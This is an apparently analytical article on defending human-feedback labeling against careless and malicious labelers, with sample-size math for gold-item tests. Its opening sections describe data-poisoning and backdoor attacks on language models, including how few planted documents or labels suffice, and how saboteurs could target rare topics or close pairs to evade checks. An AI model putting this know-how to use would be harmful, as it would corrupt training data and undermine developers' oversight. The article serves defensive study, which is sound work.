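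Rando and Tramèr thought the percentage of corrupted data mattered more than the total amount. Training twice on data with 3% corruption had less effect than training once on data with 5%, although the model saw more corrupted prompts in total. But the second pass repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones, and they never varied the size of the dataset. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) says that another project, PoisonBench, found that the effect grows log-linearly with the poisoned share. If so, each doubling of that share adds about the same amount of damage, and there is no threshold below which poisoning is harmless.

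The best evidence for the count comes from a different stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text before anyone gives it feedback. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data meant to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data.

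They found much the same in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage in which a model learns from example answers. Between 50 and 90 planted examples taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German at least 80% of the time after a hidden phrase, whether the full dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

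There are good reasons to doubt that 250 bad labels, half of one labeler's output, could do the same. Souly and colleagues didn't test preference data, and each of their planted documents contained a complete demonstration of the unwanted behavior, about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) on average. A false preference label only marks one of two responses as better, and the labeler usually wrote neither. It may also affect the language model only indirectly, through a reward model.

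More importantly, the hidden phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so adding clean text did not train the model to respond to it differently. False labels on ordinary questions, by contrast, are offset by honest labels on similar pairs. By the formula for random errors, the ranking reverses only when more than half the labels on such pairs are reversed, whether there are 100 labels or 100,000. This suggests that a backdoor depends on the number of bad labels, while damage to ordinary judgements depends on their percentage among labels on the same subject, not in the whole dataset. An attack on a rare subject can therefore succeed with very few bad labels.

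Feedback data is more exposed because it usually comes near the end of training, so less training follows that could undo the damage. Souly and colleagues found that later training on clean data weakened their backdoors, and 100 corrective examples cut the backdoors' success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%.

### What this means for 1,000 labelers

The table's figure of five labelers for Shi and colleagues' attack assumes that the five get exactly the pairs they want. If the requester assigns pairs at random, they would receive only 12 or 13 of the 2,500 most useful labels, which make up 0.5% of the total. The rest of their false labels would fall on arbitrary pairs, where falsifying 0.5% of the labels had no clear effect. Random assignment also keeps labelers from concentrating on a rare subject, since they would hold about the same small share of the labels on every subject.

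Some attackers get around this. An AI labeler that supplies all the labels has access to every pair, as does anyone who can edit the stored answers. Specialist work also reduces the number of qualified labelers. If only ten of the 1,000 labelers read Icelandic, five of them can cast half of the votes on Icelandic responses.

Taking the majority of three votes gives only limited protection against a bad labeler. With the 16% honest error rate from the previous section, and independent errors, three honest labelers reach the wrong verdict on about 7% of items. If one of the three always votes for the wrong answer, this rises to 29%, because the verdict is then wrong whenever either of the others makes a mistake. Honest labelers rarely make mistakes on clear pairs, so a lone liar succeeds mostly on close pairs, which Wu found the most damaging to get wrong.

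A bigger group can be more selective. One hundred adversarial labelers would see a tenth of all the work, and could supply 2,500 false labels if each lied on only the 25 items, out of the 500 they were given, where a false label would do the most damage. They would choose less effectively than an attacker who could see everything, so the damage should be smaller than Shi and colleagues measured, though it is hard to say by how much.

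The requester can therefore tolerate quite a few random clickers, but has to worry about a much smaller number of deliberately wrong labels on well-chosen items. Each of the hundred labelers would mislabel about 20% of items, compared with 16% for an honest labeler.

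## How many gold items does it take to judge one labeler?

The number of gold items needed to judge one labeler depends mainly on how far a bad labeler's accuracy falls below an honest one's, and on how many honest labelers the requester is willing to dismiss by mistake. Fewer than 20 gold items are usually enough to catch someone who clicks at random. Telling a labeler with a 20% error rate from one with a 16% error rate takes about 700, which is more than the 500 items each labeler answers in total in the running example.

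### If honest labelers never made mistakes

Suppose first that an honest labeler never misses a gold item. A single miss then exposes a bad labeler, and the requester only needs enough gold items to make a miss likely. Someone who errs on a share e of items gets one gold item right with probability 1 − e, and n of them in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, the requester needs that second probability to be 0.05 or less, which means

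n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e).

A labeler who guesses between two answers has e = 0.5, and five items are enough. An error rate of 10% takes 29 items, 2% takes 149 and 1% takes 299. Process Excellence Network, a trade site for quality managers, teaches the mental shortcut of dividing 3 by the error rate, which gives 300 items for 1%.

These figures are a lower limit, because honest labelers also miss gold items. If they miss 10% of gold items, 95% of honest labelers will miss at least one out of 29, and a requester who dismissed people for a single miss would lose almost the whole workforce.

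### Allowing for honest mistakes

The requester therefore has to set a pass mark between an honest labeler's accuracy on gold items, p0, and a bad labeler's, p1. Both labelers' scores vary by luck. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a single answer from the honest labeler has a standard deviation of √(p0(1 − p0)), and the average of n answers has a standard deviation of √(p0(1 − p0)/n). The same formulas apply to the bad labeler, with p1 in place of p0.

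To keep false alarms rare, the pass mark has to sit some number of standard deviations, z_a, below p0. To catch most bad labelers, it has to sit z_b of *their* standard deviations above p1. The gap between p0 and p1 must be wide enough to hold both margins, and the margins shrink as n grows. The smallest n that makes them fit is

n = [(z_a√(p0(1 − p0)) + z_b√(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1)]².

The two z values come from the normal curve. If the requester accepts that 5% of honest labelers will fail, z_a is 1.645. If the requester wants 90% of bad labelers to fail, z_b is 1.282.

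If an honest labeler gets 90% of gold items right and a bad one gets 80%, the formula gives ((1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4) / 0.1)², or about 101 items, with a pass mark near 85%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, does the same calculation for a factory whose defect rate might have risen from 10% to 20%. It rounds the result up to 102, or to 112 after correcting for scores moving in whole items. The formula relies on the normal curve as an approximation, which NIST suggests using when the requester expects at least five misses and five right answers. At a 10% error rate, that means at least 50 items.

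The 25 gold items per labeler in the running example are far too few to separate labelers with 80% accuracy from honest ones. Dismissing anyone with six or more misses removes about 3% of the honest labelers but only 38% of those with 80% accuracy. The same 25 items work very well against random clicking. With the 16% honest error rate worked out earlier, dismissing anyone with eight or more misses removes 98% of the guessers and under 4% of the honest labelers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* cites a rule of thumb that sets the number of gold items at the square root of the number of labels. That would give 22 gold items here, which is also enough to catch guessers but not much else.

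Harder items raise the number of gold items needed, because scores vary more by luck as accuracy gets closer to 50%. Distinguishing a labeler with 75% accuracy from one with 65% takes about 175 items, although the gap is still ten points.

The size of the gap matters much more because the formula squares it, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed. A saboteur who would normally be right 90% of the time but reverses 2% of their answers has an accuracy of 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10, or 88.4%. Catching them takes about 3,200 gold items, more than six times their whole workload of 500 labels. Even if experts checked all 500, they would expect to find 58 errors, compared with 50 for an honest labeler, and about 13% of honest labelers would make at least 58 by bad luck.

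The requester could reach 3,200 gold answers by pooling labelers. If one staffing agency supplied 32 labelers and each answered 100 gold items, their combined score would be precise enough to show that the group was less accurate than it should be. This helps only if the requester knows which labelers to group and nearly everyone in the group is reversing answers.

The choice of p0 and p1 determines which labelers are kept, and those whose accuracy falls between the two pass or fail largely by chance. With 102 items and dismissal at 16 misses, a labeler who is right 87% of the time fails about a quarter of the time. A requester who wants to measure each labeler's accuracy, perhaps to set their pay, needs more items. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated how precisely experts could estimate the error rate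 of a batch of 1,000 labels by checking some of them. If the true rate is 10%, checking 100 labels gives an estimate of 10% plus or minus 5.5 points, and checking 200 narrows the margin only to 3.75 points. They criticize annotation projects for usually choosing the number of checks without such a calculation and reporting the result as if it were exact.

### Testing a thousand people at once

If a test has a 5% chance of failing an honest labeler, using it on 1,000 honest labelers will lead to about 50 wrongful dismissals. Now suppose 10 of 1,000 labelers are bad, with 80% accuracy, and the other 990 are honest, with 90% accuracy. The 101-item test will catch about nine of the bad labelers and fail about 50 honest ones, so roughly 85% of the people dismissed will have done nothing wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 were bad, the test would catch about 90 of them and fail about 45 honest labelers,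 so about a third of the dismissals would be wrongful. Failing the test is therefore much stronger evidence against a labeler when bad labelers are more common.

Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016) point out in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* that dismissing skilled people also hurts the requester, because it leads to bad ratings, which most requesters can't risk.

One remedy is a stricter test. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1%, or about one honest labeler per 1,000, raises z_a from 1.645 to 3.09. If the requester still wants to catch 90% of the bad labelers, the number of gold items rises from 101 to about 207. Doubling the gold items for a fiftyfold cut in false alarms is worthwhile if the requester can supply that many. Testing 1,000 labelers this way takes 207,000 gold answers out of 500,000 labels.

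| Labeler the requester wants to catch | Honest accuracy | Bad labeler's accuracy | Items at 5% false alarms | Items at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 84% | 50% | 13 | 27 |
| Clicks at random, and each gold answer is one researcher's opinion | 73% | 50% | 36 | 77 |
| Makes twice as many mistakes | 90% | 80% | 101 | 207 |
| Is ten points less accurate on harder items | 75% | 65% | 175 | 380 |
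| Deliberately mislabels 5% of items | 84% | 79.8% | 710 | 1,540 |
| Reverses 2% of answers | 90% | 88.4% | 3,200 | 7,000 |

All of these figures assume 90% detection. The smallest are the roughest, and correcting for whole items would add about three to the 13. With the poor answer key in the second row, catching the same guesser takes nearly three times as many items.

A remedy that needs fewer gold items is to test everyone once and retest only those who fail. In the example with ten bad labelers, about 59 people fail the first 101 items. If they take 101 new items, and their luck on the second test is independent of the first, two or three honest people and about eight of the ten bad labelers fail both tests. This takes an average of 107 gold items per person.

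Factories have long used two-stage tests. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing*, from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, describes one that would suit a requester who needs a quick decision. The inspector tests 20 devices, accepts if 16 or more work, rejects if 13 or fewer do, and tests another 20 only if the count is 14 or 15. Applied to labelers' answers on gold items, this test passes 98% of labelers who are 90% accurate and rarely needs the second 20 items for them. But it also passes about two thirds of labelers who are 80% accurate. Splitting a test into stages saves items, but it doesn't make a small test any better at distinguishing labelers of similar accuracy.

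### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A requester could instead check the score after every gold item and stop once it is clear whether the labeler is accurate enough, but the ordinary pass mark doesn't work for this. If the requester dismissed anyone whose running score fell below 85%, a single miss in the first six items would get a labeler dismissed, and 47% of labelers with 90% accuracy would miss at least one of those six.

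The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the right limits during the Second World War. In his test, described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), the requester keeps a running ratio for each labeler. The ratio is the probability of the labeler's answers so far if they are bad, divided by the probability of those answers if they are honest. It starts at 1. If an honest labeler is 90% accurate and a bad one is 80% accurate, each right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, because a bad labeler is slightly less likely to answer correctly. Each miss multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

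The stopping limits depend on the error rates the requester will accept. The upper limit is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.90/0.05 = 18, and the requester dismisses any labeler who reaches it. The lower limit is the share of bad labelers allowed to pass divided by the share of honest labelers who should pass, 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105, and any labeler who drops to it passes. Anyone in between gets another gold item.

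Here is a short run:

| Gold item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Running number | 0.89 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 5.62 | 11.2 | 9.99 | 20.0 |

The ninth answer raises the number above 18, so the requester can dismiss this labeler after nine items instead of 101. Someone who clicks at random lasts about 11 items on average. Clearing a good labeler takes longer because each right answer is weak evidence. A labeler with a perfect record passes after 20 items, and each wrong answer adds about six more.

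On average, the test takes roughly 55 items for a labeler with 90% accuracy and 60 for one with 80%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average in either case, a result restated in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026). In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the saving for an idealized version in which evidence arrives continuously. When the two error rates are equal, the sequential test cuts the average number of observations by 46% at a 10% error rate and 51% at 5%. The saving is never below 36%, and it gets near its maximum of 75% only when the error rates are extremely small.

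Their guarantee of at least a 36% saving does not extend to unequal error rates. If the rates are unequal and both very small, the saving can shrink almost to nothing for whichever group takes longer to judge. But a requester with a mostly honest workforce cares more about how quickly honest labelers pass. Tightening the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises the upper limit from 18 to 900 but barely changes the lower one, so bad labelers take about 140 items to catch, while honest ones still pass after about 65. If nearly all of the 1,000 labelers are honest, the requester needs around 65,000 gold answers in total, instead of 207,000, for the same protection.

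The sequential test needs the most items when a labeler is borderline. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example in which an ordinary test for a biased coin needs 280 flips. The sequential test took 138 flips on average when the coin was fair and 76 when it landed heads 65% of the time, a larger bias than the test was designed for. When the coin landed heads 55% of the time, the sequential test took 235 flips on average, and both tests detected the bias only about half the time.

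Klie and colleagues recommend capping the sequential test at the size of the ordinary one, and applying the ordinary pass mark at that point, so that borderline cases don't run on indefinitely. They simulated this on two public datasets with known errors, counting a 1% error rate as good and 3% as bad. On news text with errors in 6.4% of sentences, the ordinary test needed 585 checks and the sequential test about 92. On movie reviews with 2% errors, midway between the two limits, the ordinary test needed 682 checks, while the sequential test needed 627 without a cap and 462 with one. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, applied Wald's idea to a different decision, when to stop buying more labels for one item. They proved that with a cap, the best stopping limits never move apart as the cap approaches, so weaker evidence can be enough to stop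 near the end.

### Labelers who change their behavior

This arithmetic assumes that a labeler's accuracy stays the same. If it can change, passing Wald's test shows only that a labeler was careful up to that point. Bragg and colleagues allowed for people who get tired or bored and start guessing, and for spammers who do good work until they think the testing has stopped. After each answer, their program chooses whether to give the labeler another gold item, give them real work, or dismiss them. It tests labelers less once their answers show they are reliable, but still checks them occasionally. In trials that included real workers on Mechanical Turk, it scored up to 111% higher than the usual method of using a fixed share of gold items, on a measure that rewards correct answers and subtracts for wrong ones and for costs.

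A labeler who knows roughly where the pass mark is can also do just enough work to pass. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) modeled a company that pays a bonus to labelers who pass a gold test. If a labeler's effort is fixed and comfortably above the pass mark, uncertainty about whether they will pass shrinks exponentially as the company adds gold items. But if labelers choose their effort, a more precise test lets them ease off until they are only just above the mark, where passing still depends partly on luck. The company can adjust the mark and the pay to maintain the effort it wants, but the uncertainty then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 100 gold items to 400 would cut it by a factor of about 2.3.

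Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens to about a hundred gold items, which fits the table for careless and unskilled labelers. But their model is about effort, so it may not cover someone who works hard and deliberately reverses a few chosen answers.

### Putting gold where the damage would be

Suppose the 2% of answers that the saboteur reverses are all on one topic, such as an election or a medicine. A random set of 100 gold items will include only about two on that topic, and 13% of the time it will include none. A set of 25 will include none 60% of the time.

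Now suppose the requester puts five gold items in that topic. An honest labeler gets each one right with 90% probability. The saboteur gets it right only when their honest opinion would have been wrong, which is 10% of the time. If three or more misses count as failure, the test catches 99% of such saboteurs and fails fewer than 1% of honest labelers. Five items now work better than 3,200 did because the accuracy gap is 80 points instead of 1.6.

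But the requester doesn't know which topic to test. If the work divides into 50 topics of equal size, five gold items in each comes to 250 per labeler, half of the workload. False alarms also add up across topics. If honest labelers have just under a 1% chance of failing in each topic, 35% of them would fail in at least one. Failing a labeler only after four misses out of five in a topic lowers that to about 2% and still catches 92% of saboteurs.

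The requester can use fewer gold items by starting with one in each topic and adding four more only in topics where the labeler misses the first. An honest labeler misses about five of the 50 first items, so the whole test averages 70 items. If failure means missing the first item and at least three of the next four, about 85% of saboteurs fail, and just under 2% of honest labelers do. That is still about 18 honest labelers in 1,000, so the requester should look more closely at a failing labeler's work on the topic before dismissing them.

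A closer look is also necessary because misses on one topic tend not to be independent. Klie and colleagues list independence among the assumptions that need more checking, since errors can depend on the text or the labeler. Someone who has misread one rule in the safety policy may miss all five gold items that depend on it, just as a saboteur would. The true false-alarm rate is therefore higher than the calculated rate. The result is still useful, because the labels on that topic are wrong whatever the reason, and the requester can throw them out or have someone else redo them.

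Treating difficulty as a topic also helps against adversaries who lie only on close pairs. By the formula used earlier, the 65% agreement among OpenAI's researchers on the hardest summaries corresponds to an accuracy of about 77%. A test of seven gold items of that difficulty, failing anyone who misses four or more, would catch 95% of adversaries who reverse their answer on every close pair and fail 5% of honest labelers. Getting experts to settle seven close pairs reliably enough to use them as gold is the expensive part.

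Some error patterns don't depend on topic. A labeler might favor one company's products wherever they come up, whether in recipes, travel plans or computer code. They would mislabel only pairs where the worse response recommends that company, so to catch them, a requester has to think of the company before writing the gold items.

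## What share of a labeler's work should be gold?

Requesters usually choose the share of gold items first, and that determines the number. Bragg and colleagues wrote in 2016 that requesters typically mixed 10–30% gold into everyone's work, often picking the figure with little experimentation. For a labeler who gives 500 labels, that is 50 to 150 gold items. CrowdFlower, then a major crowdsourcing platform, recommended 10–20%. By default it put one gold item on each page of five and required 80% accuracy, and it gave requesters very little advice on when to change either number.

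Bragg and colleagues also looked at three research teams that had paid crowds to label sentences for training software that extracts facts from text. Gormley's team used three gold items in every ten and dismissed anyone who fell below 85% accuracy or answered three or more questions in under three seconds each. Angeli's team used two gold items in every fifteen, set a pass mark of 67%, and threw out any set of fifteen in which the labeler missed both gold items. The third team stayed close to CrowdFlower's defaults. None of the teams explained how it chose its numbers.

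### What requesters do now

Current advice is just as varied. The crowdsourcing platform Toloka rates a gold share of 30% as good and anything less as low, according to its help page *Control tasks share*, last updated in 2023. Labelbox makes the first five items in a labeler's queue gold and gives each later item a 10% chance of being gold, according to its current help page, *Benchmark*. That comes to about 55 gold items in 500, though any labeler who has read the page knows where the first five are. In Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, a system for transcribing calls to a health hotline in Mozambique hides three gold recordings in each batch of 30. Khan calls the system's pass marks of 85% and 90% "educated guesses".

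CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots*, the manual for an image-labeling tool, advises giving trusted labels to 5–15% of a dataset. It says that 5% (100 images) is enough for a dataset of 2,000, but that a dataset of 30 needs eight to ten, or about 30%. Smaller datasets need a higher percentage because a handful of images provides little information about quality, whatever share of the dataset they make up.

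Appen, which now owns CrowdFlower's platform, suggests 50–100 gold items per job in its *Test Question Best Practices*, and each labeler sees each item only once. Its guide to test questions lets the requester choose what share of the work is gold. Unless the requester changes a setting, labelers have to stop when they run out of new gold items. If none are used in an entry quiz, 100 gold items allow each person 500 labels when gold is 20% of the work, or 2,000 when it is 5%.

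A high share of gold doesn't help if the requester judges people after only a few items. Toloka's sample settings ban labelers whose accuracy is below 75% once they have done seven gold items, so two misses out of seven are enough for a ban. The chance of missing at least two is 15% for a labeler with 90% accuracy and 31% for one with the 84% accuracy estimated earlier for careful researchers.

Potato's *Quality Control Features*, the manual for another labeling tool, has a sample setup with one gold item in 20 and a pass mark of 70% after ten gold items. This setup would flag 83% of labelers who guess between two answers and 6% of those who are 84% accurate. A second sample there checks labelers after five gold items and would flag 18% of the 84% group. Potato only reports flagged labelers to the requester, so wrong flags are easier to reverse than Toloka's bans.

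Recent datasets of human feedback use gold sparingly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preference labels, used attention tests for 9.4% of the tasks in a training phase and removed anyone who failed two. In the main phase, it asked labelers to explain 28% of their choices in writing and removed people whose reasons were repeatedly poor, pasted in or apparently written by AI. In all, its checks removed more than 350 labelers.

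*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) gave each labeler five checks, each a harmless image with a harmless prompt. Someone who marked everything harmless would have passed all five, so the researchers also looked for labelers who had chosen "Not harmful" more than 35 times. When a labeler made mistakes on the checks, the researchers looked more closely at their work and considered whether each mistake was reasonable.

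*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 69 of them, about half, gave no clear account of their quality checks. Only 12 used tests of the labelers.

Attention tests can also be much easier than the work. One of Potato's samples is just an instruction to select a particular answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared instructions of this kind with gold items chosen from real preference data, and learned more about labelers' behavior from the gold items.

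### The square-root rule

Each gold item helps the requester assess a labeler but uses up an answer that could have gone to an ordinary item. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance for questions with numerical answers.

Suppose labelers rate the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 100, and each response has a correct score. A labeler's rating is the correct score plus a personal bias and some random noise. For instance, one labeler might rate everything about ten points too high. The requester estimates this bias by averaging the labeler's errors on gold items, subtracts it from their other ratings, and then averages the corrected ratings for each response. If each labeler answers k gold items, r labelers rate each response, and the noise has variance σ², the expected squared error is

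(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k).

The first part, σ²/r, is the error that would remain if the requester knew every bias exactly. The 1/k accounts for the error in estimating each bias from k noisy answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15 points and three labelers rate each response, the typical error is 12.2 points with one gold item per labeler and 8.9 with 21. Knowing the biases exactly would only reduce it to 8.7.

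More gold therefore soon stops helping much, but it keeps using up answers. If each labeler answers ℓ items altogether, ℓ − k are left for ordinary work, and the number of ratings per response falls in proportion. The requester should choose k to make (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k) as small as possible. The best whole number is

k = √(ℓ + 5/4) − 3/2, rounded up,

which is slightly less than the square root of the workload. It gives 9 gold items in 100, 21 in 500 and 31 in 1,000, so the best density falls from 9% to about 3% as the workload grows.

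The table applies the formula to the 1,000 labelers with 500 labels each. It holds the number of ordinary items fixed, so more gold means fewer labels per ordinary item.

| Gold items per labeler | Gold density | Squared error, compared with 21 gold items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 83% higher |
| 5 | 1% | 11% higher |
| 10 | 2% | 3% higher |
| 21 | 4.2% | lowest |
| 50 | 10% | 4% higher |
| 100 | 20% | 15% higher |
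| 150 | 30% | 32% higher |

Using anywhere from 10 to 50 gold items works nearly as well as using the optimal 21, so the exact number matters little. CrowdFlower's default of 20% and Toloka's 30% are clearly too high for this purpose. Even using 21 has a large downside, because the gold answers produce no new labels and the remaining uncertainty about the biases does as much damage as losing roughly another 21 labels.

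The best number of gold items rises when the requester has more to learn about each labeler. If labelers have no bias but differ in how noisy they are, the 1/k in the formula becomes 2/k, and the best number for 500 labels is 30. If they differ in both bias and noise, the term becomes 3/k and the best number is 36. In general, if the formula contains a/k, the best number is roughly √(aℓ).

The requester can't subtract points from a preference label, but can give more accurate labelers more weight in the vote. If labelers make mistakes independently, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 2.2 for a labeler with 90% accuracy, 0.85 for one with 70%, and zero for one who guesses at random. One labeler with 90% accuracy should outvote two with 70%.

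The requester estimates p from gold items, but 21 items give only a rough estimate. A labeler with 90% accuracy gets all 21 right about 11% of the time, and the formula would then give that labeler infinite weight, so the requester has to cap the weights.

In the published reviews of *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, a referee asked about questions with a fixed set of answers. The researchers replied that they had found the same square-root pattern for a standard model of such questions. The number has to be multiplied by a constant that depends on the model. They didn't give the constant's value, so 21 is only a rough guide for preference labels.

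### Using the ordinary items as well

The requester can learn about labelers from ordinary items as well as gold. If one labeler consistently rates the same responses ten points higher than another does, their biases differ by about ten points, even if nobody knows the correct scores. Chains of shared items also let the requester compare labelers who never rated the same response.

These comparisons can't show whether the whole crowd is too high or too low. If everyone's bias were ten points higher, the differences between labelers would be the same. Gold is needed only to estimate the crowd's overall bias, which is a single number, and every labeler's gold answers contribute to that estimate.

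Liu, Steyvers and Ihler call a method that uses both sources a joint estimate. They analyzed the case where there are as many ordinary items as labelers and the requester assigns items at random. If n_t is the number of ordinary items, the joint estimate replaces the 1/k in the error formula with about ℓ/(n_t k). By the same reasoning as before, the best number of gold items is then about

ℓ/√n_t.

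With 50 items per labeler, this rule gives five gold items when there are 100 ordinary items and two when there are 600. The paper's simulations closely matched the rule. The proof doesn't strictly cover the running example, which has about 158,000 ordinary items, far more than its 1,000 labelers. But the rule gives only 1.3 gold items per labeler there, and the reason for needing so few still applies.

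The method depends on how the requester assigns the work. If labelers who read Icelandic never share an item with labelers who read Spanish, the ordinary items provide no way to compare the two groups' biases, so each group needs its own gold.

### Prices, football and a wrong assumption

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested the rules on two sets of real estimates. In one, 155 undergraduates guessed the prices of 80 household items. All of them tended to guess too low, so averaging more students would not have fixed the error. Correcting for bias helped much more than giving extra weight to the steadier guessers.

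In the other, 386 people predicted the point difference in 245 National Football League games, and the researchers used professional bookmakers' point spreads as the correct answers. The forecasters had no shared bias but differed in reliability, so here weighting worked better than correcting for bias. The predicted number of gold items was close to the best number for the football data. It was somewhat too low for the prices, but using it instead of the best number made little difference to the error.

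A requester often won't know in advance whether a crowd is more like the students or the football forecasters. Gold answers can help show which correction the crowd needs.

A wrong assumption about labelers can increase the amount of gold needed. In another simulation, the researchers gave the labelers personal biases but analyzed the answers with a method that assumed there were none. The joint estimate then needed gold for almost half the workload, or nearly 250 of the 500 items in the running example. Even with the best amount of gold, its error was well above that of the simpler method, which learns about labelers only from gold. The simpler method's best number of gold items stayed close to the prediction.

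The joint estimate did badly because it applied the wrong assumption to every ordinary item, and the gold items had to outweigh all of them. The researchers recommend the simpler method when the assumptions are in doubt. Preference data gives good reason for doubt, because labelers may share a liking for long answers and some may be colluding. A requester who relied on one or two gold items per labeler would be assuming that the labelers are independent.

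### Testing some labelers more than others

All of these rules give every labeler the same amount of gold. Bragg and colleagues' adaptive tester, from the previous section, instead chooses after each answer whether to assign a gold item, assign ordinary work or dismiss the labeler.

The tester assumes that each labeler is either skilled or unskilled, and either still trying or guessing. That makes four possible states, plus a fifth for labelers who have left. It can't observe a labeler's state directly, so it keeps a probability for each state and updates it after every gold answer. In the simulations, skilled labelers were right 90% of the time on average and unskilled ones 60%, and the standard setup had equal numbers of each. A new labeler therefore starts with a 50% chance of being skilled. One right answer raises this to 60%, and four in a row raise it to about 84%. A wrong answer on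 the first item lowers the chance from 50% to 20%.

The tester weighs these probabilities against the value of the work. If the requester wants at least 75% accuracy, a correct label earns one point and a wrong one loses three. Ignoring pay, a skilled labeler earns an average of 0.6 points per ordinary item, an unskilled one loses 0.6, and a guesser loses a full point. Gold items earn nothing. Testing a new labeler is still worthwhile because a few answers can show whether to keep them. Once the tester is nearly sure that a labeler is skilled, another gold item gives up about 0.6 points and is unlikely to change the decision.

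In the standard simulations, labelers had a 1% chance of giving up after each answer, so even good ones needed rechecking. After an initial round of testing, the tester settled at about one gold item in every six, and gave more gold items to any labeler who missed one.

That is a density of about 17%, a little below CrowdFlower's 20%. But a 1% chance of giving up per answer is high for long jobs, because fewer than 1% of labelers would still be trying after 500 answers. Labelers who were less likely to give up would need fewer checks, and if nobody ever gave up, it would be best to do all the testing at the start.

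In simulations, the tester beat both a policy with no gold and a fixed policy of 20% gold, whether 80%, 50% or 20% of the labelers were skilled. Its advantage was clearest when skilled labelers were rare. It had to learn the mix of labelers as it went, and at first followed the fixed policy while it gathered data.

The trials with real workers used recorded answers from three earlier Mechanical Turk jobs, in which people matched a phrase in a sentence to the right Wikipedia entry. The recordings didn't include the order of the answers, so Bragg and colleagues shuffled them and assumed that accuracy didn't change over time. They compared the tester only with using no gold and with an entry test of seven gold items, which dismissed anyone who missed more than one. These trials therefore don't show whether adaptive testing beats spreading a fixed share of gold through the work.

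The table shows how many labels each method collected, how many were correct, and the resulting score. The target accuracy was 85%, so each wrong label lowered the score by about 5.7 points.

| Recorded job | No gold | Entry test of seven gold items | Adaptive tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 3,857 labels, 79.8% correct, score −1,347 | 2,895 labels, 87.5% correct, score 482 | 2,656 labels, 90.8% correct, score 1,018 |
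| Rajpal | 8,885 labels, 84.9% correct, score −62 | 7,629 labels, 86.8% correct, score 903 | 6,867 labels, 87.7% correct, score 1,215 |
| LinTag | 3,999 labels, 76.3% correct, score −2,320 | 2,842 labels, 78.4% correct, score −1,251 | 1,253 labels, 79.6% correct, score −440 |

The tester's best result was on LinWiki, where it scored 111% higher than the entry test. Its accuracy was only 3.3 percentage points higher, on 8% fewer labels, but the entry test's accuracy was barely above 85%, the level at which a set of labels scores zero. On Rajpal the tester scored 35% higher. On LinTag few labelers were 85% accurate, so no method reached that level, and every method scored lower than collecting no labels would have.

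Some of the least accurate people on LinWiki answered a great many questions, so dismissing them early made a big difference. On the other two jobs, poor labelers tended to leave on their own after a few questions. Adaptive testing is therefore most useful when poor labelers stay, as they do in the running example, where everyone completes 500 items.

The tester didn't save much gold, either. As it learned, the average number of gold items per labeler stayed the same or fell slightly. It improved accuracy mainly by being stricter, so dismissals became more frequent and labelers did less ordinary work on average.

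A requester with few gold items also has to decide when to use them. Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, tried to predict whether a labeler's next answer would be right, using records from 49 people who had judged the relevance of web pages. They compared using all the gold at the start with using ten items at the start and spreading out the rest. With 15 gold items per person, spreading them out raised prediction accuracy from 56.1% to 58.6%. With 25 or more, the difference nearly disappeared. Spreading the gold out helped most with people whose accuracy changed over time.

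### Twenty-one gold items or 101?

The square-root rule gives 21 gold items for 500 labels, but catching a labeler whose accuracy has dropped from 90% to 80% takes about 101, as shown in the previous section. Both numbers are right, because they serve different purposes. Using 21 items minimizes the error in the crowd's combined answers, assuming that all labelers are honest but make mistakes, while the 101 items are for deciding whether to dismiss one labeler.

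Knowing which labelers are slightly worse hardly matters for the accuracy of the combined answers. If three labelers with 90% accuracy vote on an item, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If one of them has only 80% accuracy, this rises to 4.6%. If the requester dismisses that labeler without a replacement and settles ties with a coin flip, it rises to 10%. An honest but mediocre labeler is therefore worth keeping, and the requester's errors in judging different labelers partly cancel out when the labelers' answers are combined.

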